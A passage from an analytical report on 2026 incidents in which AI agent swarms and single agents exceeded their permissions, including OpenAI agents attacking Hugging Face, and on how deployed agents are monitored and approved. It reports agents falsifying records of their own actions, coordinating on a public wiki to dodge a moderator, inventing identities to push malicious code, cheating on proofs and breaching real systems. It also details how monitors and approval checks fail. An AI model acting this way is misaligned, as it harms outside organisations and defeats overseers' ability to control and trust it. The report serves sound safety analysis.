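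The mistake lasted partly because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could not tell the others that the simple flag had passed. The belief also had a credible source in the paper. Unlike the AI Village agents with their imaginary contact list, the ExploitGym agents had no human to correct them, because nobody was following their conversation.

The mistaken belief also led some agents to learn to falsify the records of their own actions to fool the imagined check. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, all of them small and obvious tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI's monitors read different logs from the ones it gave the researchers. Both investigations found little evidence that agents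 wanted to deceive humans, but a false record misleads a human reader even if the agent wrote it to fool a scoring program.

### Four causes

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and goals that agents adopted from one another.

The reward hacking began in training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. Developers can't punish every shortcut, because an unexpected shortcut is often what they want from a capable agent.

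The figures on persistence are the clearest. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that a model had already solved. The more agents reasoned, the more likely they were to use the board.

The tasks that the models never solved were not necessarily impossible, however. Wijk and colleagues report that the test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken through the intended flaw. That would be at least 269 tasks, about 70 more than OpenAI's models had failed to solve. Perhaps the models had solved some of these by another route, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted. Either way, OpenAI had given many agents a task that they could not complete honestly, without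 giving them a good way to report that.

OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication arose from legitimate training. It trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and in rare cases agents without the tool improvised their own channel. Typically, an agent left a note for itself in a shared place, and another agent found it and realised that other agents were present. During one of the research model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

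The fourth cause, deference to other agents, is the most specific to swarms. One agent planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second had no more right to approve the attack than it did. Reid and colleagues had warned about such deference, which here overrode the first agent's correct judgement.

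All four explanations are plausible, but OpenAI reached them by reviewing records afterward. It has not published a rerun of the test with only solvable tasks or without the message board, so nobody knows how much each cause contributed. The causes also overlapped. An agent that Wijk and colleagues quote justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". It might have stopped if either reason were removed, or the remaining reason might have been enough for it to continue.

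### Three missed warnings

OpenAI's staff had three opportunities to intervene before the attack.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Nothing that OpenAI reports |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
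| 5 July | After the package store failed, responders found an unauthorised user and signs that agents had gained administrator control | They repaired and rebuilt the store, and tests resumed on 7 July |

People at OpenAI had therefore seen the message board at least twice before the store failed. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the response on 5 July were not aware of the board or its significance.

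On 5 July, staff closed the route that the agents had used, withdrew their credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. These steps would have been sensible against an ordinary intruder, but OpenAI was running these agents itself. It then restarted the same test, with the same unsolvable tasks and another shared store, and agents were exchanging messages again within about a day.

OpenAI believes the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible, but OpenAI tested the monitors on the incident after improving them with knowledge of it. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the agents kept running even after a security tool raised an alert and responders correctly identified the source. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals should have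 led to an earlier response.

### Would it happen outside a test?

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages that diverted agents from their goals. The agents had also been assigned to hack, and they lacked the protections of a commercial product. OpenAI's comparison with its production harness suggests those protections make a very large difference. When the company ran its automatic reviewer on records of the incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards, but they too think the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the steps.

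These are good reasons not to expect an office assistant to break into another company's servers, but they apply much less to the events that came before the attack. The first notes, in May, came from agents that could not open a file, which happens in offices every day, and had nothing to do with a hacking test. A filter for dangerous hacking requests would not flag a polite note asking for a missing file.

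Agents set up message boards repeatedly, so the first step in the sequence was not rare, though the whole sequence may be. They were exchanging messages in one copy of the package store in May and in a second copy in June. On 8 July they started two boards within hours of each other. Researchers at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to improvise such boards since at least May.

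Only one agent has to start a board, even if very few would, because the others only have to find it. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would leave a note for others when it gets stuck. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one would do so is about 86%.

GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement also weakens the argument that the problem lay in an unreleased model. Agents running this public model reproduced one of the attacks and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. They ran without the usual safeguards, so their conduct shows what the model can do but doesn't show how it would behave for customers. Sol agents made up only about 5% of the attackers, which may mean that they were less likely to join or only that there were fewer of them. The published figures can't settle this because they omit how many agents of each model OpenAI started.

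The manufacturer with 200 invoice agents could see the early stages of this problem without any hacking. An agent that has to match each invoice to a delivery record can't finish its task if the record is missing. Even in the tightly bounded version, all the agents add entries to the same list of proposed payments. If they can also read the list and it has a free-text comment field, they can use it to exchange messages. One agent could ask how the others deal with missing delivery records, and another could reply that the clerk accepts a guess. That exchange wouldn't look like an attack, and the company might notice only when its records stopped matching its deliveries.

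Although OpenAI considers the incident rare, it calls the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and expects other companies' models to reach similar abilities soon. These positions are compatible because an event that is unlikely in any one test can still be likely to happen somewhere as more companies run large groups of capable agents.

How likely such an attack is remains unknown, because the 1,200 agents influenced one another and so count as a single case, like the agents in a simulated town. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI also left open whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Answering these questions would take repeated runs in a closed environment, some with solvable tasks and others with no shared store. OpenAI has locked away the research model that led the attack, so for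 now the runs would have to use other models.

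## Case reports: other agents that exceeded their permissions

By the end of August 2026, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had also reported agents that strayed from a test into real systems. Most of these cases involved one agent working alone, usually with an internet connection left open by mistake. They are therefore better evidence about carelessly set boundaries than about swarms. Agents influenced one another in two cases, one at AISI and one at OpenAI.

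The table compares eight cases and leaves out the attack on Hugging Face.

| Developer | Date | Test or live use | Agents | Freedom that was too wide | Harm | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Kiro) | December 2025 | Live use | One | An engineer's role with more permissions than expected | One service interrupted in one region | Not stated |
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | April to July 2026 | Test | One at a time, in four runs | Unintended internet access | Credentials taken; access to several hundred rows of a company's data | Up to almost four months |
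| Anthropic (Claude Mythos 5) | April to July 2026 | Test | One | Unintended internet access | Malicious code ran on 15 systems; a security company breached | Up to almost four months |
| Anthropic (internal research model) | April to July 2026 | Test | One | Unintended internet access | One company's application breached | Up to almost four months |
| OpenAI (wiki posts) | May to July 2026 | Probably a test | Many | Ability to write to public websites | At least 15,000 unwanted edits | Nine days for a moderator; nearly 15 weeks for the public |
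| OpenAI (outside tester's environment) | Reported July 2026 | Test | One | Unintended internet access | A real website breached | Not stated |
| Anthropic and OpenAI (AISI's test) | 25 to 28 July 2026 | Test | Several, tested separately | Internet access left open on purpose | None found | Three days |
| Meta | Reported August 2026 | Test | One, as far as reported | Unintended internet access | An outside organisation breached | Not stated |

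### One supplier behind four cases

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude's task in all six was to break into a fictional company's computers and fetch a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside testing company, supplied the environment. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

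Three models made the same mistake but reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The fictional company given to Claude Opus 4.7 shared its name with a real website. In four runs, the agent couldn't reach the simulated target, so it found the real company and attacked that instead. It eventually recognised in each run that the system was real, but recognising this never led it to stop. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

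Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. It had reasoned early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but convinced itself it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but it had already run on a scanner at a security company Claude had never heard of. Claude used the credentials it obtained there to go further.

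The third and newest model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found that the server had no connection to the exercise. Anthropic considers the pattern consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The models also encountered different evidence at different points, so the newest one may simply have had the clearest warning.

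OpenAI (2026) reported a very similar case in Irregular's environment. Its model, too, had been told it had no internet access, and it broke into a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. Irregular also told OpenAI of related incidents at other developers in the same environment. Four rows of the table therefore come from one supplier, whose mistake exposed several developers at once. They are closer to the correlated failures of identical agents than to four independent signs that developers configure their tests badly.

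Little is public about Meta's case. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026), a misconfiguration gave a model internet access during a security test, and the model broke into an outside organisation. Meta compared the case to the breaches at other companies.

### Agents that reused what others had left behind

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. AISI left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking requests. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not approved.

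In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

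Nine of the ten runs were with Mythos 5 (21% of its 43 runs) and one was with GPT-5.6 Sol (3% of its 35). The other five models had no such runs. These percentages are a poor guide to how each model behaves alone, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found these and used them. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent used an access key that another developer's agent had left in public.

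AISI was testing each agent separately, but the agents still formed a swarm in the sense that matters for safety, because they could affect one another through a public website. Separating agents from the same developer would not have prevented this, since the access key passed from one developer's model to another's.

The causes resemble those at Hugging Face. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond its scope. AISI does not think this explains everything, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI says the prompt named several systems as out of scope, but it did not explain how agents could use the internet. The technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison acknowledges that it is unclear how far the model understood that it was dealing with real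 people. This matters for judging the model's honesty, but the maintainer would have faced the same fake identities either way.

### A message board on a public wiki

Before they attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a German programming wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, to exchange test answers and advice. Fortune (2026) reports that the advice covered cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. Anyone can edit the wiki, so the agents could post there without breaking in.

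Willison dates the first posts to 24 May 2026. A moderator began deleting them on 2 June, but in the week from 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits. On 19 June, they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. One agent posted a warning, and agents began saving copies under names that started with ZZZ. Apart from a last flurry at the start of July, activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down.

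The episode is good evidence of a risk specific to groups, because one agent's observation of the pattern of deletions was available to all the others. An agent working alone would have had to notice the pattern itself. The number of agents is uncertain, though. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names, but an agent can use several names and several agents can use the same one.

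### Amazon's coding agent

The best-known case from ordinary work concerns Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, and its cause is disputed. The Decoder summarises a *Financial Times* report in which four unnamed people said that engineers at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud division, let Kiro make certain changes in December 2025. They said Kiro decided to delete and recreate part of the system, which interrupted a service for 13 hours.

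Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "not AI". Someone had misconfigured an access role, a mistake the company says could happen with any tool. The interruption affected only a program for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second outage entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

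Both accounts can be true. The role determined how much damage was possible, and Kiro chose the action that did the damage. Gizmodo objects that although a person could have made the same error, an agent made this one. The difference matters in a swarm, because 200 agents with such a role will make a rare destructive choice far sooner than one agent would. Narrowing the role limits the damage that any of them can do.

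Amazon has since required peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. The Stack points out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer. If another agent can be the peer, the safeguard may not work, because agents in Hugging Face's PyBot experiment traded approvals.

OpenAI has described a less damaging case in its own work. IT Brief UK reports that one OpenAI model retained instructions less reliably over long sessions, and in one example it unnecessarily started a second agent session to reach an office tool. Limits on running time and on starting new agents directly address this kind of behaviour, whereas a narrower role might not have prevented it.

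### Boundary, permission or choice

Ordinary mistakes in setting limits were part of nearly every case in the table. In five of the eight, somebody had misconfigured a boundary and left an internet connection open. In Amazon's case, an engineer had excessive permissions. AISI chose to leave the connection open and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI has not published a specific cause for the wiki posts, though it concedes that some of its models lacked "the ideal restrictions".

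The models' choices mattered too, most clearly in four cases. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a system was real, and Mythos 5 dismissed its own correct suspicion. At AISI, an agent invented false identities without being told to deceive, and the agents on the wiki worked around a moderator. A correct boundary would have prevented much of this, but so would a model that stopped as soon as it had good evidence that it had left its test.

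Developers have a reason to emphasise the boundary, because a misconfigured setting is easier to fix and less embarrassing than a model with poor judgement. Anthropic calls its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That description is fair to the extent that Anthropic had given Claude false information about its environment, but it is less convincing for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 had the correct information and kept going.

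Only two of the eight cases involved agents that affected one another, or three of nine if the Hugging Face case is counted. The single-agent cases still apply to swarms in one respect, because every member of a swarm can misread its situation in the same way. But they can't show how quickly a bad idea spreads through a group or whether the group would correct it.

### Incidents without a denominator

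These cases don't establish a general rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten in 122 are about one in 12, a rate nearly 2,000 times as high. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in the agents' situations. All of AISI's agents had a hard task, an open connection and no filters. Anthropic counted every run in which internet access was possible, and many of those agents may never have had a working connection or a reason to look for one. The number of runs in which the connection was open would be a more useful denominator, but Anthropic has not published it.

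Most other cases lack even a rough count of total runs. Amazon has not said how many changes Kiro made without trouble, and Meta has not said how many tests it ran. A list of incidents leaves out the uneventful runs, so it can make misbehaviour look more common than it is.

There have probably also been more incidents than are known. Anthropic's earliest case dates from April, but the company found it only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The two affected organisations that it had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing. Developers that have not searched their records may have similar cases, and the reports cluster in July and August partly because that is when people searched. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. The later reports are further evidence of a pattern, but several involve the same supplier,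 so they are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated reports would be.

Disclosure is also largely voluntary. OpenAI acknowledged the wiki episode only after independent researchers had published it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI then wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. Unnamed sources made the Kiro outage public. Outsiders seldom read the records of companies that use agents in ordinary work, so the small number of reported live cases is weak evidence that such cases are rare.

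Volunteers have tried to fill the gap by searching public web pages for traces of agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that they kept finding new sites after the wiki became known. This method misses agents that use only private channels. It also leaves some doubt about who ran the agents, which Fortune (2026) describes as "seemingly" built by OpenAI.

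By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. It is still searching about 50 petabytes of data, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* counts four Australian government bodies among those notified and is tagged with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The number of notifications doesn't measure how serious each case was, since an organisation whose site received unwanted posts counts the same as one that lost data.

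Incident databases don't solve the problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-written summaries, and at least three of its entries cover the wiki episode. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the episode to spring 2024, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) gives May 2023 as its start. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) merges it with the Hugging Face attack. Anyone counting entries would find a series of incidents going back three years, although the wiki episode happened only once, in 2026.

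### California's claim of more than 80 incidents

The largest published number of such incidents comes from a lawsuit. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". It also alleges that agents accessed foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, and that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has tested these claims.

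NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the company also said in its defence that it has published a technical report, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. In the quoted statements, OpenAI neither confirms nor disputes the number. The cases at Anthropic and Meta support its point that the problem is widespread, but they don't show whether its own precautions were adequate.

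Even if the number is correct, it is hard to interpret. The attorney general's office also refers to "at least 80 cyber incidents", but an agent can escape its developer's control without attacking anyone. The rate also depends on how many agents OpenAI ran in the period. Eighty incidents would be one for every 1,250 agents if it ran 100,000, and one for every 1.25 million if it ran 100 million. The complaint is also not reliable on every detail. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says it discovered the attack through an alert on its own systems.

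The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's view that the attack was "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth before safety. A list of the 80 incidents would help test that view, especially if it gave the number of agents in each and the date OpenAI noticed it. The list would also show whether groups like those on the wiki and at Hugging Face are rare or common among OpenAI's incidents.

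## Observation: how much freedom deployed agents have today

Incident reports rarely include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, but records of ordinary use partly fill that gap. Records from early 2026 mostly describe agents under fairly close supervision. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, usually worked for less than a minute before it stopped, and agents running on Anthropic's models seldom took irreversible actions. These limits had loosened by the autumn. Software approved most of Claude Code's actions by default, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each run about 10,000 or more agents at once on their own research.

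### How long agents work alone

The most detailed record is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on logs from Claude Code and from the public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. The Claude Code logs contain whole sessions, so researchers could see when the agent started, when it stopped and when a user interrupted it. The API logs cover thousands of customers, but Anthropic could analyse only single tool calls in them, such as reading one file or sending one email. Claude classified the records because privacy rules kept staff from reading them.

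A turn in Claude Code runs from the user's instruction to the moment the agent stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile duration rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Because the rise was gradual and didn't jump when new models came out, Anthropic thinks models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. That is plausible, but turns also get longer when users set bigger tasks, and turn length doesn't measure the quality of the work. Anthropic's internal data are more relevant. Between August and December 2025, the number of times people stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, although Claude judged the successes.

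Turn length also understates how much work a group of agents does. If an orchestrator runs 20 subagents in parallel for 45 minutes, they do 15 hours of work, but the turn counts as 45 minutes.

In June, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 interactive sessions from 235,000 people. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the decisions about how to build it. Each instruction set off about ten actions overall, with about 12 for users who knew their subject well and five for novices. The knowledgeable users also succeeded more often, but they presumably gave better instructions too, so this doesn't show that giving agents more freedom helped.

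### Approval, interruption and irreversible actions

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. New users used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that, with experience, people move from approving every step to watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong.

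The interruption figures are weaker support for this than they look. Turns differ in length, so more interruptions per turn don't necessarily mean closer supervision. If long-standing users' turns contain 12 actions and new users' turns contain five, as with experts and novices in the June data, long-standing users would interrupt about once every 133 actions and new users once every 100. This is only a rough check, because knowing a subject is different from knowing Claude Code.

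On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This safeguard doesn't depend on an attentive user, although Anthropic doesn't know whether Claude stopped at the right moments. In a swarm, the question may go to an orchestrator instead of a person.

The public API data cover a wider range of work. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% figure is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Apparent human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

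A 0.8% rate of irreversible actions is low for one assistant but not for a swarm. At that rate, if the 200 invoice agents took 6,000 actions an hour between them, 48 would be irreversible. The rate in an accounts department could be much higher, since nearly half the calls in the sample came from software engineering, where people can usually test a change and undo it.

Anthropic also had Claude score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Fetching patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Meeting reminders scored 1.7 for risk, only slightly less than trading cryptocurrency, so the scores are a rough guide at best. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest actions were security tests, which is only partly reassuring because tests can reach real systems. Epoch AI, a nonprofit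 that tracks AI progress, reported that agents attempted exploits on its website in October 2026 during an evaluation involving Trajectory Labs, a testing company.

### When software does the approving

By the summer, Anthropic had concluded that many users approved permission requests out of habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accepted 97% of them, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. On 14 August the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a separate model checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude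 apps on these plans.

Most permission requests are probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic got better evidence from a controlled experiment in which it had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect when reviewers almost never see a bad action. The testers weren't working on their own code, and developers with something to lose may pay more attention. But to match auto mode, those developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

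The other evidence for auto mode is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. Trajectory Labs also tried to hijack three Claude models in auto mode with hidden instructions, using 72 scenarios run ten times each, and never succeeded. Even without these safeguards, however, Anthropic's latest models had already resisted all but 0.09% of attacks, so the test is weak evidence of what auto mode added.

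In the same test, automatic review made a clearer difference to OpenAI's Codex, reducing the share of successful attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. Anthropic commissioned the comparison, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and he doubts that the check would catch harmful code in an outside package that an agent runs during routine work.

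Replacing user approval with automatic review removes an unplanned limit on a swarm's speed. An agent that waits for a click can go only as fast as its user, and few people could click for 200 agents at once. With automatic review, all 200 can run at full speed, and if the software overlooks a kind of dangerous command, every one of them can run it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

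### What developers disclose

Few companies publish usage data like Anthropic's, so outsiders have to judge most agents by their developers' documents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), led by Leon Staufer of the University of Cambridge, collected what the developers of 30 leading agents had made public. Its researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent and found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). The gaps were mostly in safety and in how agents interact with other systems, the subjects that matter most for a swarm.

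According to the AI Agent Index, developers had published a safety document about the agent itself for only four of the 30 agents. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and the researchers found no outside testing for 23. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% had replied by publication, and only four had substantive comments.

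The Index also rates autonomy on a five-level scale. Chat agents are at levels 1 to 3 because they wait for the user after each turn. Browser agents are at levels 4 and 5 and give the user little opportunity to step in while they work. Business agents are at levels 1 and 2 while a customer is designing them and at levels 3 to 5 when in use. Coding sessions with a user at the keyboard are therefore a poor guide to agents in general. The ratings describe how much freedom a product allows, while Anthropic's logs show how much of it people use.

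### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a swarm had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents working at once found such a breakdown after 88 hours.

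The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their own group. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated them throughout. They could pursue any line of proof but had no approved route to the live internet, so they had a great deal of autonomy but little authority. Such isolation can fail, as OpenAI found in July, so an outside check of the safeguards would be useful.

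Staff steered the work more than the headline figure suggests. They gave different groups different versions of the problem. When nearly 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, staff moved agents over from other problems and showed them that solution. Staff also used Codex to gather the best ideas from each group and pass them to others, so people controlled this channel between groups. But within the groups, agents sent 2.7 million messages, far more than staff could read.

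OpenAI released the proof in Lean, a computer language in which a program verifies every step, so outsiders can check the result without trusting the agents. This matters because agents may fake success. The Next Web reports that when Google DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 formal conjectures, 14% cheated despite instructions not to. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reported in September that Lean had confirmed the proof but mathematicians were still working through the 166-page paper. Lean can't check whether the formal statement captures the problem as the Clay Institute posed it. NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?* explains that the institute considers a solution only after it has been published in a qualifying outlet, two more years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

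This is the strongest evidence so far that a very large swarm can produce something of great value. It is less clear how much of the result was due to the swarm, because OpenAI has not reported what one agent, or a hundred, would have achieved with the same model and computing budget. Willison estimates that the tokens (word fragments) for all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million.

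Two mathematicians had also come close with far fewer agents. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year with Codex and Claude. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours about their results. It denies that its staff or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. That possibility affects how much of the proof the agents can be said to have discovered unaided, but not whether the proof is correct.

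Mathematics also suits a swarm unusually well. Agents can divide the work by trying many approaches at once, and in experiments teams did best on divisible tasks. A failed attempt harms nobody. Invoice agents have no equivalent of Lean that can certify a payment before it goes out.

### Thirty thousand agents inside one company

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 Anthropic agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. They were probably more like agents run by different employees and sharing a database than a single planned team.

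Software screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August the agents made more than a billion decisions, about 45 per agent per hour, and the software blocked one in 47,000, or about 21,000 in all. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of these cases. If people had spent 30 seconds checking each decision made in August, the work would have occupied about 52,000 of them full time.

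A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the software misses most of what they do wrong. Planted bad actions, like those in the experiment with paid testers, would help distinguish the two. The software does catch some serious mistakes. Anthropic says the automatic check caught an internal agent that tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. The case also shows how much authority a single agent can have.

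The benefits are harder to verify than a proof. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. The estimate comes from Anthropic's internal records, and the share of work that agents lead doesn't show how much faster the work gets done. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

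Even that cautious estimate is open to dispute. Anthropic had earlier argued that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that speeding up employees' work about fivefold would be enough. The same measured gain could therefore mean a small acceleration or a large one. OpenAI's figures are also hard to interpret. Its experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too.

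Extra agents also help less once people become the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review had become the constraint inside Anthropic by the middle of the year. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Anthropic's plan to embed independent evaluators may provide better outside evidence. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the evaluators will get access comparable to that of Anthropic's employees.

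### OpenClaw and Moltbook

People run OpenClaw assistants on their own devices, and no company screens every action the assistants take. Of the products here, OpenClaw comes closest to an open release of agents with wide freedom, because each owner decides what the agent may do. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as a lasting workspace, with files, a command line, a browser and permissions, plus reusable procedures for tasks, called "skills". The workspace lets an agent resume a job after an interruption and build on earlier work.

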